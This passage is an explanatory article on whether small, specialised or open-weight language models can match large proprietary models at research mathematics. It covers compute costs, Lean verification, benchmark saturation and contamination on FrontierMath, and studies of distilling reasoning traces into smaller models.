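# Small specialised models and large general models in research mathematics

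## How language models are built and made to do mathematics

A language model is a computer program that continues a text, one small piece at a time. Mathematicians began to use such programs in earnest during 2025, at first mostly to find references and later to help work out proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). By the autumn of 2026, language models could solve major open problems in many fields, according to a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026).

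The language models that do research mathematics are mostly very large and general, and a few companies own them. They may not have to be large. A much smaller model might do the same work, and so might a model trained mainly on mathematics or a system that combines several modest parts, perhaps with extra computation to make up for what each part lacks.

If only the largest models can do research mathematics, their owners decide who may use them and on which problems. OpenAI's notice *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) described a model that the company was running internally on open problems. Eight days later AGMAI, a group of mathematicians that advises AI companies, published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models closed to other scientists. The mathematician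 Marco Gualtieri goes further, writing in *Mathematics and the LLM* (2026) that the companies' objective seems to be "the privatization of all scientific inquiry". Access is a concern whatever the companies' motives, because a mathematician who subscribes to a model relies on the company to keep offering it.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, holds that following a proof should in principle require no proprietary knowledge or equipment. It advises mathematicians to consider whether "non-proprietary, energy-efficient, or small-scale systems" are enough for their task. Whether they are enough is an empirical question, and discussing it first requires some vocabulary.

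### Tokens, parameters and training

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings of characters. A token is often a whole common word, and sometimes a fragment of a rare one or a single symbol. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and combines these lists with its own stored numbers, layer after layer, to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

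The stored numbers are the parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Training sets their values. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run the model over text. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Current models go through trillions of tokens during pretraining.

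Developers make models large because size reliably improves this kind of prediction. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the prediction error by about 0.95, as long as there was enough data and computation. However, their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they measured the error on web text, which is very different from mathematical proofs.

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes how this design replaces one component of the network with many parallel "experts" and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameter count covers everything it stores, while its active parameter count covers only what it uses for a given token, which is the chosen experts and the parts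 that every token passes through.

After pretraining, a model continues text, so it may follow a hard problem with another hard problem instead of a solution. Developers then train it to solve problems. They can use worked solutions, including ones that a larger model wrote (distillation), or let it attempt problems and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. A model trained this way typically writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace contains trial calculations, abandoned approaches and conversational remarks. In one run of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, it included the phrase "something truly outlandish, a 'Crazy Ivan' maneuver", a reference to a sharp turn that submarines make. A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, each of which takes computation to generate.

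### What it costs to train a model and to run it

Two rules of thumb give the cost, and both go back to Kaplan and colleagues. To process one token, a model uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so with N active parameters it performs about 2N operations. Training needs that forward calculation and then a backward one, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much. That makes 6N operations per token, and for D tokens of training text:

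training ≈ 6ND operations  
running ≈ 2N operations per token

Take a model with 4 billion parameters and another with 400 billion active parameters, and suppose that developers train each on 10 trillion tokens. The small one needs 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²³ operations and the large one 2.4 × 10²⁵. To write a token afterwards, the small model needs 8 billion operations and the large one 800 billion. A trace of 20,000 tokens therefore costs 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations on the small model and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on the large one, so the small model can make a hundred attempts for the price of one. (What a hundred attempts are worth is another matter.)

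Dividing the rule for training by the rule for running shows that a model of any size must process 3D tokens in use, three times the number it was trained on, before running it has taken as much computation as training it. For the two models above, that is 30 trillion tokens, or 1.5 billion traces. A company spreads the cost of training over all its users, while a mathematician who downloads a finished model pays only to run it.

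In a mixture of experts, the N in 6ND has to be the number of active parameters, since using the total would count computation for parameters that sat idle. Memory use depends on the total, because the machine has to keep every expert loaded. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) describes this tradeoff between saving training computation and using more memory. Computation can also grow while the number of parameters stays fixed, as in the looped models in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), which pass each token through the same block of parameters several times.

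Long traces strain the second rule. To write a token, a model also consults the tokens before it, and the full formula in Kaplan and colleagues has a term for this:

2N + 2 × (layers) × (tokens so far) × (width)

A model's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the extra term because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), which deals with long reasoning, keeps it. In the standard dense design, the extra term equals 2N once the text is twelve times as long as the model is wide. That happens after about 37,000 tokens for a 4-billion-parameter model with 36 layers and a width of 3,072, and after about 197,000 for a dense 400-billion-parameter model with a width of 16,384. At the 37,000th token, the large model therefore needs about 58 times as much computation as the small one, rather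 than the 100 times given by the 2N rule. Many newer designs shrink the extra term, but the 2N rule tends to overstate the advantage of small models when the traces are long.

### Small, specialised, modular and open-weight

A system can have any one of four properties without the others, but people who hope for an alternative to the largest models often treat them as one.

Language models are called small based on their parameter count, but there is no agreed limit. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?* covers models of up to around 10 billion parameters, some of which run on a laptop. A higher limit of about 40 billion total parameters is still practical, because at two bytes per parameter a model of that size takes up 80 gigabytes, which fits on one or a few accelerator chips. Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is small by either standard, but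 it is a general model, built for conversation and programming as well as mathematics.

A specialised model is one whose developers focused its later training on mathematics, or on one branch of it. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to write proofs that a computer can check. The larger of the model's two versions has 671 billion parameters in total, so a good result from it would be evidence that specialisation helps, but not that small models can do well.

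A modular system divides work among separate parts. AlphaEvolve is a modular system built around a large general model, Google's Gemini. Gemini writes computer programs intended to construct some mathematical object, and an evolutionary search keeps the programs that score well and has Gemini vary them. AlphaEvolve was not open to the public when Quanta Magazine described it in April 2026.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone with the right machines can run it. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. By the 2N rule, it needs about as much computation per token as a 32-billion-parameter dense model. But its active parameter count understates the hardware it needs, because all its parameters must be held in memory. That takes about a terabyte even at one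 byte per parameter, and few mathematics departments have a machine with that much.

The leading American laboratories do not publish the sizes of their best models. Tao (2026) calls the inner workings of proprietary models a corporate secret in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. Outsiders can guess at size from price and speed, but these also depend on hardware and on what a company chooses to charge. Nobody outside the companies can therefore plot mathematical ability against size for the strongest models. The 400 billion active parameters in the example above are only an illustration.

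### Proofs, checkers and attempts

A proof in ordinary language is an argument written for people. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because the numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, and 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Research proofs work the same way over many pages, and they omit steps that an expert reader can fill in. Checking one takes an expert's time, and models make this harder because they can produce wrong arguments that look much like right ones. Tao adds that even their correct proofs often explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly.

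Lean is a programming language in which one can state a theorem exactly and prove it in explicit steps. The proof is a computer file, and a core program called the kernel checks every step. The documentation for *verify proof*, a checking tool from Axiom Math, gives the example of stating that `a + b = b + a` for natural numbers a and b, with `sorry` in place of the missing proof. The proof is `Nat.add_comm a b`, which refers to a fact already in Lean's library. Real proofs run to thousands of lines, but the kernel checks them in the same way. Lean also records which axioms a proof rests on, so a reader can see whether someone has added an extra assumption.

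The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For instance, Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers so that the result is never below zero, which makes 2 − 3 equal 0. Someone who forgets this can prove that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every n, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. According to Lean's reference manual, a passed check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the informal one. The checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also has authors confirm that they have proved what they claim. People have to check this by reading the statement and the definitions it depends on. This is more important after autoformalisation, in which a machine translates ordinary mathematical text into a language such as Lean, because a person may not have written the formal statement.

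A verifier is any program or model that checks whether an answer or a proof is correct. For a problem with a numerical answer, it can be a few lines of code that compare two numbers. For a formal proof, it is Lean's kernel. For a proof in prose, it is usually another language model, which can make mistakes, including the same ones as the model that wrote the proof.

A harness is software that calls a model many times, splits up the problem and checks the results. In October 2025, the mathematician Ernest Ryu did this by hand while working on a problem in optimisation with ChatGPT. He read each attempted proof, kept the correct steps and put them into the next prompt. A harness automates that loop and may run it thousands of times. The same model can perform very differently with and without a harness, so a comparison between two models has to state which harness, if any, each one used.

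Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes four attempts at each of ten problems, and solves three on the first attempt and two more on a later one, its pass@4 is 50%, while its pass@1, counting only first attempts, is 30%. Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if nobody could have told the correct attempt from the wrong ones. This matters little for proofs in Lean, because the kernel can identify a correct one with little computation, but when the attempts are prose proofs of an unsolved problem, someone has to read them all.

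## What it would mean for a small model to match a large one

A model's score on a set of problems depends on how many attempts it gets. Whether a small model matches a large one therefore depends on what the comparison holds equal, and people who use the word "match" may mean any of four things:

- *Matching per attempt*: each model makes one attempt at every problem, and they solve equally many.
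- *Matching at equal cost*: each model may spend the same amount on every problem, so the cheaper one gets more attempts.
- *Matching in the limit*: with no limit on attempts or time, each model would eventually solve equally many.
- *Matching with a delay*: a later small model reaches the level that the best large model has today, although large models have improved in the meantime.

An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose two models work on 100 problems, a perfect verifier recognises every correct solution, and an attempt costs $1 with the small model and $50 with the large one.

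| | Small model | Large model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with one attempt per problem | 30 | 60 | Large |
| Solved with $50 per problem | 67 | 60 | Small |
| Solved with unlimited attempts | 70 | 90 | Large |
| Solved by next year's version, one attempt per problem | 62 | 85 | Small, against today's 60 |

The small model's results in the first three rows assume that it solves 28 of the problems on every attempt, has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of another 42, and never solves the remaining 30. One attempt at each problem therefore yields about 28 + 42/20 ≈ 30 solutions. With fifty attempts, the chance of solving each of the 42 at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, so the total rises to about 28 + 39 = 67. More attempts cannot raise it above 70. The total of 67 would be lower without the perfect verifier.

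Real comparisons are messier because attempts and costs are not fixed quantities. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular, all of them open in August 2026. The test belongs to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Each attempt allowed a model up to 72 hours and $300, and the model could run programs, search a stored collection of papers and delegate parts of the job. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, settled none.

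OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness metered it at an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones. At the real rates, Astra's third solution had cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom struck it from the score, which would otherwise have been three. Counting operations instead of dollars would keep prices from affecting the score, but outsiders would need the models' parameter counts, which the companies keep secret.

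Nobody can observe whether a small model would match a large one given unlimited attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra many further attempts, some with larger budgets. Spending rose from about $20,000 to over $220,000, and the number of conjectures settled rose from two to five. Astra failed all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, about three per conjecture. Three failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that solves it in 30% of attempts still fails three times in a row about a third of the time.

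*How far behind are open models* compares open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and puts the open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private problems and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Many open-weight models are very large, so small models could be further behind. A small model that matches a large one after a delay is good enough for a mathematician who wants help with routine lemmas, since the lemmas do not get harder in the meantime. It is not much use for being the first to prove a famous conjecture, because a theorem stays proven and mathematics is cumulative, as djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

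### From final answers to new theories

A small model may also match a large one at one kind of mathematics but not another. The kinds below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

A final-answer problem has a definite solution, such as a number or a formula, and a program compares the model's answer with the stored one. In FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of this type, a model submits a short Python function that returns the answer. The grading program doesn't check the reasoning, so a model can extrapolate from a pattern in small cases and get full marks without proving anything. A high score on these problems is therefore weak evidence that a small model can write proofs.

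In proof competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, human graders mark the whole argument. Several AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025. For large models, this turned out to mean a good deal for research, though Quanta Magazine observes that it did not have to, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls expecting a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and new insight. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize-class problem by December 2027, and it did so in 2026.

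That history is about large general models, which combine skill at short arguments with very broad knowledge. A small model trained mostly on competition problems may have the skill without the knowledge, in which case its Olympiad score would be much weaker evidence of research ability.

A small model has its best chance of matching a large one at equal cost when it writes formal proofs of given statements, since Lean's kernel can check many attempts with little compute. But a formal test also measures how well a model writes Lean. After an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof, the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of those lines were needed because the proof relied on a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library. A model can thus fail in Lean with an argument that a referee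 would accept. A small model with a lot of practice in Lean may also outscore one that has better mathematical ideas. Success at formal proof therefore predicts success at prose proof only to the extent that both need the same ideas.

Short lemmas from unpublished research are closer to a mathematician's daily work. In tests such as the First Proof project, the organisers collect results that they or their colleagues have proved but not published, and experts read the models' proofs. A small model that did well on such a test would probably be useful to working mathematicians. Its success would not show that it could solve famous open problems, because each lemma has a known, short proof.

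For some open problems, the solution is an object that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI has a separate collection of these problems. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), a mathematician must confirm a solution after the program accepts it. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their programs might miss correct solutions. Most open problems instead need a general proof, which Lean or expert readers must check.

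A small model that solved a famous problem would prove that size was not necessary for that problem. Its success rate would still be unknown, because people announce successes and not failures, as Tao complains in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote. Researchers can measure the rate by testing the model on a fixed list of open problems and counting the failures as well as the successes.

The last kind of work is choosing the questions and building the theories, which neither a program nor a referee can assess quickly. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom also quote, says that finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the proof of his own best theorem felt obvious once he had seen the result. In The Washington Post (2026), the mathematician Lauren Williams gives the example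 of a geologist who asks for the average colour of a rock on Earth, which is probably not an interesting question.

Success on open problems may predict little about a model's ability to choose questions, since someone else chose the problems. As of July 2026, Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that developing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant further step. Choosing questions may also not be a skill that can be scored. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects that asking what will happen to mathematics makes mathematicians into spectators, and argues that they should ask what they want to make happen. If what counts as interesting is partly up to mathematicians, there is no fixed standard by which a small model could match a large one.

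### How FrontierMath wore out

Most claims that one model matches another rest on benchmarks, which become less useful as models improve. FrontierMath, for example, has hundreds of original problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark, models solved under 2% of it. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, almost exactly the median prediction in a survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

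Scores then rose much faster than forecast. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026. Tier 4 scores rose even faster. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and a few months later Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*.

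All of these scores belong to closed models from the leading companies. If open-weight models lag by 8 to 10 months, as they do on private benchmarks, the best ones in September 2026 would be at about the level of the closed models around the end of 2025, or near 40% on the whole benchmark. That is only an extrapolation, and it gives no estimate for small models. Epoch AI's tests on open problems don't help much either, because the company typically runs flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on its collection of checkable problems, and the first five models on the Erdős conjectures were all closed.

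Some of the rise came from fixing errors in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. When a stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses credit, so scores from before and after the update are not quite comparable.

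A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high, say 98%, that it can no longer separate them. A small model that scored 95% on it would look nearly equal to a large one, even if the large model could solve far harder problems. Scores at the bottom of the scale can't separate models either. Four of the five models scored zero on the Erdős conjectures, as a far weaker system would. Astra's two successes against none are weak evidence by themselves, because if Astra and one of the others were equally able and had two successes between them, Astra would have both about a quarter of the time. The repeat runs are stronger evidence, since Astra settled the same two conjectures in all ten of its attempts at them.

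Single runs are noisy on FrontierMath as well. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both. A gap of two problems between a small model and a large one could therefore be due to chance.

Benchmarks also lose their value through contamination, when the problems or their solutions get into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Keeping the problems private helps, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it. When GPT-5 Pro was tested, that part included 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. The model solved three of those 28 and five of the 20 that OpenAI did not have, so there is no sign that access helped. Public benchmarks are more exposed. Contamination would explain why open-weight models trail by less on them,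 though developers may also tune their models to public tests.

Open problems are free of contamination until somebody solves them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, two months after Epoch AI set up the test. For later models, Epoch AI's solution is to exclude every conjecture whose solution appeared before their training data ended. This works for comparing future models with each other, but it makes it almost impossible to show that a small model has later matched a large one. A small model trained in 2027 could not be tested on the conjectures that Astra settled in 2026, and Astra solved none of the rest.

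According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the organisation's Greg Burnham concluded in May 2026 that new benchmarks have to give up at least one feature of the classic ones. Classic benchmarks used text only, took little time, were easy to grade, and covered tasks at which human experts still beat the models. The Erdős conjectures, for instance, lack the last feature because no human expert had solved them.

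### Systems that are hard to classify

The four kinds of match assume that one can tell a small system from a large one. That is not always easy.

The mathematician Ravi Vakil and his colleagues used DeepThink and FullProof, two systems that Google DeepMind built on its large model Gemini and specialised for proofs. According to Quanta Magazine, the systems first proved a simple case of a statement in algebraic geometry. The mathematicians saw from this proof how the general argument should go, sketched it, and had the AI fill in the details. As with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, this success is not evidence about small models, because the systems retained all of Gemini's knowledge.

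A small model that calls a large one for help is harder to judge, because the amount of text each model writes is a poor guide to its contribution. In the earlier example, with 4 billion and 400 billion active parameters, the large model needed a hundred times as much computation per token. If the small model writes 990,000 tokens and the large one 10,000, the large model has written 1% of the text but used about half the computation, and it may also have supplied the only new idea. A comparison at equal cost can add together what both models cost to run. But for someone who hopes to do without the large companies, the whole system counts as large. Running the system again without the large model would show how much the small one can do alone.

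A small model that has learned from a large one needs no such help when it runs, and a mathematics department can own it outright. How much computation it took to produce is less clear. Suppose the large model in the example writes a million reasoning traces of 20,000 tokens each for the small one to learn from. Writing them takes 1.6 × 10²² operations, about 7% of the computation used to pretrain the small model, so including it hardly changes the comparison. Pretraining the large model, however, took a hundred times as much computation as pretraining the small one. A department choosing which model to install can ignore that computation, but it must be counted when asking whether mathematics could do without large models altogether, because the traces would not exist without the large model. And if a student model can never overtake its teacher, it can at best match the large model some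 time after the large model is built.

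## Training on reasoning written by larger models

Whether a student model can outperform its teacher depends on what it learns from the teacher's reasoning traces, and that depends on how developers produce and use those traces.

### How distillation works

Developers first collect problems and have a teacher model write one or more traces for each, then discard the bad traces. If a problem has a known answer, the usual filter keeps only traces whose final answer matches it, as Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase describe in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026). Lean can filter formal proofs, and a grader model can filter prose proofs, though less reliably.

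The student then trains on the remaining traces by the same method as in pretraining, with the teacher's tokens as the ones to predict. For a problem x and a trace with tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the program tries to minimise a quantity called the loss:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's token, given the preceding text. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher wrote something the student was unlikely to write. The method needs only the teacher's text, so it also works with closed models whose owners do not reveal token probabilities.

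Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used this method to prepare a system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. They chose 15,879 difficult proof problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro make several attempts at each, with up to 400,000 tokens per attempt. If no attempt seemed fully correct, the model had up to three rounds of revision. It also wrote assessments of the proofs, and assessments of those assessments. After filtering, the collection had 414,890 examples. Most were assessments of proofs (236,360), and 58,543 were first attempts at a proof. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, is also a large model, with 550 billion parameters.

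### What the student copies

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether student models need correct solutions to learn mathematics. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 reasoning traces for each of 3,000 problems, which gave 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong answers. They then trained one copy of each student on the correct traces and another on the wrong ones. On five mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on the wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones.

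The choice of problems also mattered little. Training on 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked about as well as training on 16,000 problems with four attempts each. Students even improved after training on problems they could already solve. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn ways of working, such as splitting up a problem and sustaining a long derivation.

This does not mean that errors are harmless, because a trace with a wrong answer may still be right in almost every step. The benchmarks also used mostly competition problems, for which the students probably already knew the necessary facts. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives a company's internal documents as an example of facts a model may lack. A model that has never seen the documents can only guess at their contents, whatever its size. Similarly, a few thousand traces on other subjects won't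 teach a student the facts of a research field known from a few dozen papers.

Rare ideas are probably also harder to pass on than habits such as checking the previous step. A decisive idea might take up 30 tokens in a trace of 20,000, or 0.15% of the text. The student model may assign those tokens low probability, so they may count for more in the loss, but they appear in one trace, while phrases that start a check appear in thousands.

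### DeepSeek-R1, s1 and LIMO

In January 2025, DeepSeek trained six smaller models on 800,000 samples generated by R1, its reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives their scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, the 7-billion model 55.5%, and the 32-billion model 72.6%. R1 itself scored 79.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model that did not write long reasoning traces, scored 9.3%.

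DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That model reached 47.0%, so training on R1's traces helped a model of this size far more than long reinforcement learning without them.

Other groups soon found that a student could learn a lot from far fewer traces. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write a trace for each, and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7%, compared with the teacher's 60.0%, when the software extended the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" wherever it would have stopped.

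Training on all 59,000 traces gave a score of 53.3% on AIME, only one more problem solved than with the selected thousand. Training on a random thousand gave 36.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that only 53.6% of the selected traces were correct, which is consistent with what Yu and colleagues later found.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1% on AIME. They argue that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and that the examples showed it how to apply it. The method took more work than the size of the training set suggests, because they started from tens of millions of problems and used R1 and other strong models to find the difficult ones.

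### Other sources of training data

A model can also learn from its own correct solutions. In expert iteration, the model attempts each problem many times, a verifier picks out the correct attempts, and developers train the model on them, then repeat the process with the improved model. The model learns nothing from problems it never solves. If it solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution, and training on that solution makes similar ones more likely in the next round.

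*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) examines a method in which the same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher sees certain extra information. When the students were tested with long reasoning switched on, the gains were modest for all but the smallest model. With long reasoning switched off, the gains came largely from students learning to reason at length from a teacher. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 3.6 points with itself as teacher, but 13.8 points with Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model of the same size that reasons at length.

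Autoformalisation supplies new problems but not their solutions, so it still needs a prover that can solve some of them. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used one model to translate ordinary problems into Lean, then translated the statements back and discarded those that no longer matched the originals. A 32-billion-parameter prover made two attempts at each remaining statement, and only proofs that passed Lean's check were kept. When a problem failed, language models wrote simpler versions that avoided that kind of error.

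In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempts and the teacher scores every token. In the usual version, the score is

log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is about −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. Scoring the student's own output addresses a weakness of ordinary distillation, in which a student sees only the situations that its teacher gets into. If that student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a situation it was not trained on.

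Thinking Machines Lab shows the teacher's token scores for a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave bad scores to the tokens where the reasoning went wrong, but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the earlier tokens.

Scoring every token provides much more information than a single verdict on the whole attempt. Thinking Machines Lab cites a comparison by the Qwen3 team, which started with a distilled model that scored 55.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. However, on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which closed models often do not provide.

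Distillation from a larger model can also undo what a student has learned. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher. The student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning. The same happened when the teacher was the student's own earlier version. The larger teacher had been trained the same way as that earlier version and apparently had nothing new to teach.

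In an experiment in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), teachers with additional training helped the student even on problems the teachers could not solve, so they were contributing something other than correct answers. Teachers trained with the same recipe as the student did not help, even on problems they could solve.

### More traces, stronger teachers and larger students

Additional traces help less and less. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on traces for 400,000 prompts and reached 60% on AIME. Extrapolating from the trend, the lab estimated that ordinary distillation would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On-policy distillation reached 70% with about 77,000 prompts beyond the original 400,000.

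*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports a similar flattening at a smaller scale. As the number of examples grew from 16,500 to 88,900, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 71.8% to 79.7%, but the last two increases in examples added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, started higher and gained less, rising from 77.9% to 80.6%.

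The effect of the teacher is less predictable. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models answer the same 5,000 problems and trained five student models on each teacher's traces. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks for some of the teacher-student pairs.

| Teacher | Parameters (billions) | Teacher's score | Qwen-3-4B student | Qwen-3-14B student |
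|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 91.1 | 55.8 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 88.3 | 47.9 | 66.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 85.2 | 61.2 | 77.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 | 72.7 | 40.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4 | 87.3 | 61.9 | 76.8 |

The 4-billion-parameter student scored six points higher when trained on traces from a teacher of its own size and family than on traces from R1. Yang and colleagues found that the best traces contain tokens to which the student assigns low probability but which still rank near the top of its candidates. They measured this by dividing the average rank of a trace's tokens by their average surprisal (−log p), and a low ratio went with good results for all five students.

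On-policy distillation has the same problem. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, tried 25 pairs of Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, on school and competition problems. The smallest student peaked at 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, but at only 37.7% with the largest and strongest teacher. For teachers no larger than their students, Bao and colleagues fitted a formula:

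1 − G = 0.97 × S^(−0.30) × T^(0.27) × (1 − g)^(0.95)

G is the student's best accuracy, g is the teacher's accuracy, and S and T are the student's and teacher's sizes in billions of parameters. With the same teacher, doubling the student's size cuts its remaining errors by about 19%. Between two equally accurate teachers, the smaller one is better. When the teacher is larger than the student, the formula treats it as if it were the student's size, because the teacher's extra size brought little or no benefit.

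Two teachers of equal size and accuracy can still affect a student differently. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a teacher that reasoned more briefly lowered its student's score from 58.96 to 56.88, possibly because the student could not follow the shortened steps.

Kajitsuka and colleagues think that such effects matter less in practice. Some earlier comparisons used only problems that both teachers had solved, which removed a strong teacher's advantage on hard problems. When each teacher could contribute every problem it solved, the stronger one produced better or equally good students on tasks where the teachers' abilities differed widely. But these tasks were puzzles such as sorting words, and on mathematics benchmarks distillation usually lowered the scores of their students, which had already gone through instruction training.

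In research mathematics, a larger teacher's advantage on hard problems may be decisive. A 4-billion-parameter teacher can write good reasoning traces for competition problems, but it may be unable to write anything useful about a question at the edge of a research field.

The student's pretraining also matters, sometimes more than its size. With the same traces from R1, Yang and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B student scored 28.1, about half the Qwen-3-4B student's score. Size does seem to limit very small students. In *AgentArk* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters stopped improving once more than five cooperating models supplied its traces, while one with 8 billion kept improving slightly.

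### Do small models depend on large ones?

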